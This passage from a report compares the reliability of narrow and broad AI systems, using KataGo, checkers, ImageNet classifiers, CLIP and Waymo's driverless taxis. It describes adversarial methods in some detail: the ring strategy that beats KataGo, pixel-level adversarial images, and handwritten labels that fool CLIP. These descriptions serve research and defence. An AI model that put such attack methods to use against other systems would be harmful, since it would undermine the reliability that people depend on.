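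Small changes to the pixels also leave out much of what happens to a real camera. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movement, but only over tiny distances, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set involves a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Researchers attached a second network that generates pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The combined system has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so a tool can check whole ranges of positions. However, any proof concerns generated pictures, and it applies to a real runway only as far as the generator can reproduce what the camera would capture.

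### A superhuman Go program and its adversaries

Go seems much better suited to proof than photographs are, because the task is narrow, the inputs are legal board positions, and the rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins.

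KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To predict KataGo's replies, it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't read the numbers inside the network. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

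The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues stopped this by preventing KataGo from passing until passing was safe. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

They trained another adversary against the corrected program. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it all. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even at ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

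Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary still lost to human amateurs, so it had not become better at Go in general.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and won even after giving it nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

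### Each defence met a new attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The new versions learned to beat the original adversary, but after more training against these versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, to test whether the original design caused the weakness. The table gives win rates for attackers that used rings. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

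| Defence | Search by the defender, in visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| None, 2022 network | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| More such practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

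These figures show that none of the defences removed the flaw, but they can't be used to rank the defences because the attackers received different amounts of training. The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

Defending against a known attack was fairly easy, but the defence did not carry over to slightly different rings, which humans found no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same weaknesses, so it may seldom see the positions that would expose them. An adversary can therefore create a distribution shift using only legal moves. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not involve rings, in which KataGo gives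 away two stones for no benefit.

A different network design may help more. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with the more usual kind so that their program could better relate distant parts of the board. An adversary's success rate fell from 70% to 24%, which is still far from a guarantee against attack.

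강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. The conditions favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on the second game, explains that he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. Shin won that game by settling much of the board early and protecting his lead. This was ordinary Go, so the result is evidence about KataGo's strength under those conditions but doesn't settle whether the ring attack still works.

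### Checkers, where the search could finish

Checkers shows that a game-playing program can have a worst-case guarantee. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved by computer that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake (*Checkers Is Solved*, 2007). Their program, Chinook, can use the result to avoid ever losing, whatever its opponent plays.

Checkers has about 500 billion billion possible positions, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2007). *Checkers 'solved' after years of number crunching* (The Kurzweil Library, 2007) reports that the proof took far fewer calculations, about 10^14 over 18 years. To show that one player can avoid losing, a program must consider every move the opponent might make, but it needs only one good reply to each. It can ignore positions that arise only from other replies.

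The guarantee applies to games from the normal starting position, but some checkers games begin with three prescribed moves. The University of Alberta (2007) team had to solve 19 of these openings to establish the guarantee, and planned to solve the rest.

The same approach is hopeless for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. A computer checking a billion billion positions every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

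### Why a narrow task was not enough

KataGo does one job, as ACAS Xu and Chinook do, so narrowness alone can't explain why only the other two have useful guarantees. The number of possible inputs is part of the explanation. With five inputs, a verification tool can cover a useful range of encounters, although even ACAS Xu became difficult to verify when a property covered nearly all of them. One set of control problems in the 2026 competition covers every possible state of the system, but its networks have only two to six inputs, while photographs have thousands. A Go position has only 361 points, but a game lasts hundreds of moves, and the opponent can choose among many continuations at every turn.

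The cases also differ in whether anyone can write down the right behaviour. For ACAS Xu, engineers could describe each situation with physical quantities and compare the network's advice with a lookup table. For photographs, they have only labelled examples. Go falls in between, because the rules define a win exactly but not the best move in a given position. A tester can recognise a lost game without being able to list the mistakes a program must never make.

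Whether people find a network's failures also depends on how they look. KataGo had built an excellent record over years of ordinary use, and the ring attack came to light only when researchers trained a program to find weaknesses. But such a search can't show that no weaknesses remain, because a better adversary may still beat KataGo where an earlier one failed. By contrast, if Reluplex finishes without finding a counterexample, none exists in the region it checked, barring rounding errors.

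This makes it harder to compare the failure rates of narrow and broad systems. Public chatbots attract many people who try to make them misbehave, while a specialised program may have only users who want it to work. A specialised program with fewer known failures may be more reliable, or it may be that nobody has tried hard to make it fail.

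## Image classifiers trained on one dataset and on the open web

Lenat argued that general knowledge would cure the brittleness of narrow programs, but this went untested in the 1980s, partly because nobody had a broad enough system to compare with the narrow ones. Image recognition later made such a comparison possible. Researchers could take networks trained on one labelled collection of photographs and networks trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, give both the same pictures, and count the mistakes.

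### A thousand categories and one score

ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs. Its most widely used version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, such as payphone, rocking chair and suspension bridge. An ImageNet classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture's pixel values and produces a score for each of the 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the network to raise the score of the category that matches each picture's label. The trained network's answer is the category with the highest score, so it gives one of the 1,000 categories even when the picture shows something else.

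A classifier's accuracy is the percentage of pictures it labels correctly in a test set not used to train it. Researchers used the same ImageNet test pictures for nearly a decade, and by 2018 the best networks labelled about 83% of them correctly.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested that figure by building a new test set following the original method. They took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied much of ImageNet, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. They paid online workers to look at 48 pictures at a time and select those that belonged to a given category. The new set, ImageNetV2, contains 10,000 pictures that workers selected about as often as those in the original test set.

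Every network was less accurate on the new test set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could account for only about one point of each drop.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. If years of competition had tuned the networks to the old test pictures, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, because they had the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder, because of small differences in how people had selected them.

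They tested this by making two more sets from the same supply of photographs. Compared with the original set, accuracy was about 12 points lower on the first new set, 3 points lower on a set of pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2 points higher on a set of the pictures that workers selected most often. All three new sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website, but average accuracy differed by 14 points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring sets.

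### A classifier without a fixed list

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with its accompanying text.

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. OpenAI's announcement of the system, *CLIP*, describes the training task as working out which of 32,768 pieces of text belongs to a given picture. Training adjusts both networks until the numbers for a picture are close to those for its own text and far from those for the other texts.

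To sort photographs of dogs and cats with CLIP, a user types "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the text whose numbers are closer to the picture's. The user can switch to other categories by typing new text, without further training. CLIP can therefore do a wider range of tasks than an ImageNet classifier, and it also learned from a wider range of pictures. OpenAI tested it on more than 30 datasets, whose tasks included recognising actions in videos and working out where a photograph was taken.

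### Accuracy beyond what the original test predicts

A more accurate classifier usually does better on unfamiliar pictures too, so a high score on them may only reflect a high score on the original test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure that corrects for this, called effective robustness. It is a network's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy predicted from its original score. The prediction comes from a line fitted to the results of ordinary ImageNet networks.

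For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' line is:

predicted accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The best version of CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on its labelled examples. For a model with that score, the trend line for ImageNet-trained models predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness on that set was about 5.7 points.

Before CLIP, such gains were rare. Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, including 86 with some feature intended to make them robust. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several kinds of natural shift. Even then, a network trained on 11,000 categories gained only 2.1 points, and some trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. One network trained on 300 million pictures fell slightly below the line.

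The table compares CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet alone. The ResNet figures come from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original test photographs | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same recipe | 65.6% | 70.1% |
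| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in odd places | 36.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other artworks | 39.8% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 27.6% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a similar network got wrong | 4.5% | 77.2% |

The two models score almost the same on the original test, but ResNet-101 makes more than five times as many mistakes on artworks. The last row exaggerates the difference. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50, a closely related model, misclassified, so ResNet-101's low score is partly a result of how the pictures were chosen.

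CLIP did less well on other tasks. OpenAI reported that CLIP was barely better than guessing at counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car, and worse than specialised classifiers at telling apart car models, aircraft variants or flower species.

Radford and colleagues also specialised CLIP by using ImageNet's labelled photographs to fit a classifier to the numbers that CLIP produces for each picture. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. A gain of that size on ImageNet would normally bring gains on the shifted sets too, so the specialised version had lost some of its effective robustness. Other researchers, whose work Fang and colleagues cite, found that effective robustness declined almost steadily as they adapted a broadly trained network to a new task.

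### Varied pictures, not captions

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so the table alone can't show what made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the possible causes one by one in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

The first experiment compared two networks trained on the same 463,622 photographs from ImageNet's training set. One was trained with text, as CLIP is, using the titles, descriptions and tags that people had written for the photographs on Flickr. The other was trained with ordinary category labels. The network trained with text was no more robust.

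Next they kept the web pictures but removed most of the language. They started with a network trained on 15 million varied Flickr pictures without any text. They then trained it to recognise ImageNet's categories, using captions only to label pictures whose captions contained a category's name. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same 15 million pictures with their full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were well above the line for ImageNet networks by similar amounts.

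Fang and colleagues found that the variety of the pictures was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, after ruling out the size of the training set, the wording of the categories and CLIP's method of matching pairs. Size was ruled out because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, likewise found that ordinary classifiers with labels taken from captions could be even more robust than CLIP-style models trained on the same data.

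In these experiments, broad training data reduced failures on unfamiliar pictures, while the ability to perform many tasks made little difference either way. The second network in Fang and colleagues' web experiment could only sort pictures into ImageNet's categories, yet it was about as robust as CLIP. A company could therefore get much of the benefit of broad training data in a product with a single narrow purpose.

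### Had CLIP already seen such pictures?

The web has many sketches and cartoons, so CLIP may have done well on the shifted sets because its training data contained very similar pictures. If so, the sets were a distribution shift for ResNet-101 but not for CLIP.

There is some evidence for this. OpenAI's training data are not public, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched for near-copies of the test sketches in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. They found near-copies of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had near-copies, but only 35% of those least like anything in its training data.

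The researchers then removed web pictures that closely resembled the test sketches. For each sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web picture that resembled the sketch more closely than that one did. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest recognised 44.8% of the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet network with the same score on the original test would be expected to recognise about 14%, so CLIP kept most of its advantage.

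However, deleting the look-alikes of particular test sketches still leaves other drawings. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the training data may still contain sketches of cats, and a network can learn from those what sketches are like. In a follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the pictures in an earlier pruned collection, or about 12 million, were artworks. They could identify only a few thousand in ImageNet's training set with the same confidence.

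They therefore trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that a separate classifier had identified as natural photographs. This version did markedly worse on drawings and paintings. They concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new kinds of pictures came from having trained on them.

This changes the explanation more than the practical result. Someone who needs a system to recognise drawings benefits from one that has learned from drawings, and broad data are more likely to include them. But it weakens the case that broad training prepares a network for any kind of image. OpenAI found that CLIP read printed text well but recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, against 99.75% for people, and attributed the poor result to a lack of similar pictures in the training data.

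The objection is also weaker for photographs. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed look-alikes of the ObjectNet pictures from a small CLIP model's training data, its accuracy on ObjectNet fell only from 44.0% to 43.7%. That is still above ResNet-101's 36.6%, even though the CLIP model scored about eight points lower than ResNet-101 on ImageNet.

### Adversarial images and words on paper

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score of the correct answer, changes all the pixels slightly to lower that score, and repeats. ImageNet classifiers have this weakness, and broad training did not remove it. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that CLIP without any defence classified less than 0.2% of adversarial images correctly on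 several datasets. A defence that alters the picture again before classifying it raised accuracy on those datasets to between 9% and 52%.

CLIP also has a weakness that ordinary ImageNet classifiers lack. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (2021) reports that written words in a picture could override what the picture showed. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because it had a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it, an example that The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* also describes. CLIP also classified a poodle as a piggy bank when the picture had dollar signs on it.

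OpenAI's researchers traced such errors to individual units in the network. One unit responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. Units like these help CLIP recognise the same idea in a photograph, a drawing or a sign, but they can also make it mistake a written word for the object it names. An attacker can exploit this with just pen and paper. ImageNet classifiers avoid the problem because they don't normally learn to read, so CLIP's added ability brought a new kind of error.

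### Models of 2025 and 2026

Many current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, process the picture with a network trained the way CLIP was, and they have inherited CLIP's weakness to written words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26% on average. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies the parts of the image network that respond most to text. Altering those parts, without retraining, substantially improved several current models' answers about pictures with misleading text.

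Classifiers fitted to ImageNet still outperform general assistants on ImageNet's own categories. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 31,250 test pictures from 625 categories. They had people relabel the pictures because many of the original labels were wrong or named only one of several objects.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | 1,894 pictures whose original label was wrong |
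|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, fitted to ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |
| SigLIP 2, similar to CLIP | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o, general assistant | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, general assistant | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |

Correcting the labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from about 14 points to 8. The last column suggests this happened because the specialist had learned some of ImageNet's labelling patterns, including the mistakes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so later assistants may have narrowed the gap further.

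This comparison uses ImageNet's own pictures, so it doesn't measure effective robustness. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey, warns that models which do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts or screenshots. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which tested vision-language models on naturally difficult pictures, concludes that the models' image networks still need to be more robust. Neither paper shows that the advantage over ImageNet classifiers has disappeared, but both give reason not to treat it as protection against distribution shift in general.

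A specialist fails less often on the kind of picture it was built for, but a broadly trained network fails much less often on many other kinds. The specialist's advantage matters more for a camera above a factory conveyor belt, while the broad network's matters more for an app that accepts whatever people upload.

### Whether breadth made checking harder

Neither kind of classifier has a useful worst-case guarantee, because proofs about image classification cover only small changes to labelled images. CLIP's greater breadth therefore involved little loss of guaranteed reliability.

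Breadth improved testing in one way, by making a model's ImageNet score a better guide to its performance elsewhere. ResNet-101 scored 77% on ImageNet but only 37% on ObjectNet, while CLIP scored 76% and 72%. CLIP's scores were closer because it had not trained for the ImageNet test. OpenAI compared classifiers trained on ImageNet to a student who has studied only past exam questions.

An ImageNet classifier has a fixed list of categories, whereas CLIP's users can give it any list they choose. In one experiment, OpenAI gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that mixed racial categories with terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32% of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. Adding the label "child" reduced this to about 9%. Testing CLIP with one of these lists would therefore have revealed little about how it performed with the other.

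General assistants are also harder to score because they answer in free text, which a tester must convert into a category. Kisel and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision scored 43% when they gave it all 1,000 category names and accepted only an exact match. It scored 62% when it answered freely and a program matched its answer to the nearest name.

Testers also need to know which data a system was trained on. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's analysis of overlap between CLIP's training and test pictures, because the company has not released the data. CLIP's breadth did not force that choice. But checking isn't easy with public data either. To find the artworks in LAION's public collection, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues had to label 19,000 of its pictures by hand and train classifiers to sort the rest.

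Ordinary test photographs would be unlikely to reveal CLIP's mistake about the apple with the iPod label, however many a tester used, because few of them contain a misleading label. OpenAI's researchers found the weakness after examining the units inside CLIP and noticing that some responded to words as well as objects. When a system has many abilities, a tester has to discover them before deciding which combinations to test.

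## Driverless taxis: reliability bought by limiting where they drive

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Like an image classifier, a Waymo car has to interpret whatever its sensors pick up, and nobody has a worst-case guarantee that it will do so correctly. But Waymo can choose the streets and weather its cars drive in, whereas the maker of a photo app has little control over what people upload. Waymo has also widened its limits over time, so we can see what happens when one kind of system takes on a broader job.

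### The operating domain at work

Waymo's cars carry passengers only in areas the company has mapped, on road types it has approved there, and in weather it considers manageable. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo first offered the public freeway trips on 12 November 2025, to some riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In California, Waymo also needed approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to expand its driverless area, and a letter from the state's utilities commission, CPUC (2026), deals with the updated passenger safety plan that went with the expansion.

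Waymo can narrow its cars' operating domain within hours. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the company changed its weather controls and the cars' maps that same day to exclude more places and times with a high risk of flooding. This was the interim remedy in a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall means changing their software or their permitted use.

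A car can also have trouble during a trip. Waymo's system is at level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, so it must reach a safe stop by itself if it cannot continue. In a confusing scene, it can request information from a remote worker, but the worker doesn't drive the car.

These limits are a form of abstention on a large scale. Waymo declines whole journeys that its cars might handle badly, so its crash rate covers only the journeys it accepts.

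### How many miles without a failure?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, we need a run of successes so long that a system with a failure rate of p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

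Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so the number of trials needed is about 3/p. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, this approximation gives 300 trials, and the exact answer is 299.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. They compared the cars with US drivers as a whole:

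| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

Measuring the rate of an event that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much driving. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the test would then have to rule out that a less safe system had only one death by luck. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that a car was safe enough.

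According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the maker of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to run a commercial service. By the 3/p rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury crash rate is below 60 per million miles, which is about 16 times the rate for human drivers where Waymo operates.

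The approval therefore has to rest mostly on other evidence. Waymo prepares a safety case, a structured argument that combines test results with an analysis of possible hazards. A safety researcher in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, considers it more realistic to ask how much confidence driving adds to what such precautions already justify. The answer depends heavily on the initial confidence, and strong claims remain hard to prove.

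### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
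| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

These rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The comparison depends on the baseline. Waymo starts with police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive within each county. Suppose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. They average five, but if Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, the right baseline is 6.8.

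Police also never hear about many minor injuries, whereas Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to NHTSA. Waymo therefore raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Even without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

The baseline also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. It also includes old cars with fewer safety features. To address this, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021.

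The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception to Waymo's advantage. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

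In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo argued that its car had braked quickly enough to make the impact much less severe. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Axios that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand and not needed a panic stop. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records. One crash isn't enough to show whether Waymo's cars lack this kind of judgment, and their overall injury rate suggests that they are safer than the average driver even if they do.

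### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo's 271 million miles do not show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, though they nearly match the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That calculation requires no deaths at all, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over 271 million miles, but about a fifth of the time they would have one or none by chance. The national rate is also a poor baseline for city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads.

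The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, and a mile driven in Phoenix in 2023 is weak evidence of how a new version will drive in Atlanta.

Waymo's fleet now drives 275 million miles in about a year and a half, so distance is no longer the obstacle it was in 2016. But the company could drive that far only because it was already selling rides. The mileage is strong evidence that the service has prevented injuries, although most of that evidence came after regulators had allowed the cars onto the road.

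### More cities did not mean more crashes

If breadth reduced reliability, we might expect Waymo's crash rate to have risen as the service spread. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, a team that includes Waymo researchers, analysed its first 7.14 million driverless miles, and later versions of Waymo's own figures continue the series:

| Miles driven up to | Total miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline |
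|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 | 0.41 | 2.80 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.71 | 3.90 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The first rate is based on only about three crashes, so the rise after 2023 may be chance. The last two rows are more informative. Subtracting one from the other leaves about 61 injury crashes in 100.6 million miles, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.71 before. These extra miles include all of Waymo's driving in Atlanta, which the December total left out. The human baseline was also lower for the extra miles, at about 3.6, so part of the improvement may come from driving in safer places. Crashes in which an airbag deployed rose slightly, from 0.28 to about 0.32 per million miles, but there were too few to rule out chance.

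In Atlanta, Waymo had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, against a human baseline of 6.44. That is a larger relative advantage than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, where Waymo has driven many more miles, so adding cities did not noticeably make the service less safe. But a new city with similar streets and mild weather only modestly widens the conditions Waymo drives in. None of the five cities has much snow, and the figures exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them to compare.

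### Freeways brought a new kind of failure

Freeways were a larger change. On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

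Waymo stopped freeway trips, updated the software and began to resume them on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, however, it recorded eleven more incidents involving closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

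The June recall applied specifically to the cars that could use freeways without a driver, which is good evidence that a wider domain can bring new failures. It isn't evidence of a high crash rate, since none of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. Without a comparable count for human drivers, we can't tell whether people make the same mistake more or less often.

The incidents also show a weakness in the 3/p rule, which treats miles as independent trials. Seven cars running the same automated driving system made similar mistakes on one day, so their miles were not independent. A large fleet driving through similar conditions can therefore provide less evidence than its mileage suggests.

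### School buses and a change of software

Not every new failure came from widening the domain. US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and move off. The feature had not caused this problem before the change, much as a rule in XCON could work until an engineer altered another rule it depended on.

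Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November and knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Austin's school district, which had counted 19 incidents, asked Waymo to stop driving when children usually travelled to and from school, according to a letter from NHTSA. This would have narrowed the domain by time of day. Incidents continued after the correction, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began reviewing the recall on 6 November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction.

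Regulators documented the incidents in Atlanta and Austin, which had joined the service fairly recently. Expansion may therefore have exposed the fault more often, but the recall report attributes the fault to the software. Waymo can run a taxi service without freeways, but it would be hard to avoid every street that a school bus might use. An operating domain limits the roads and the weather, but many kinds of event can still happen on a permitted road in good weather.

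### Tesla's wider domain

Tesla sells car owners a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which they can use on most US roads, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla can offer the system in a much wider area than driverless taxis cover because it relies on the driver to catch the system's mistakes.

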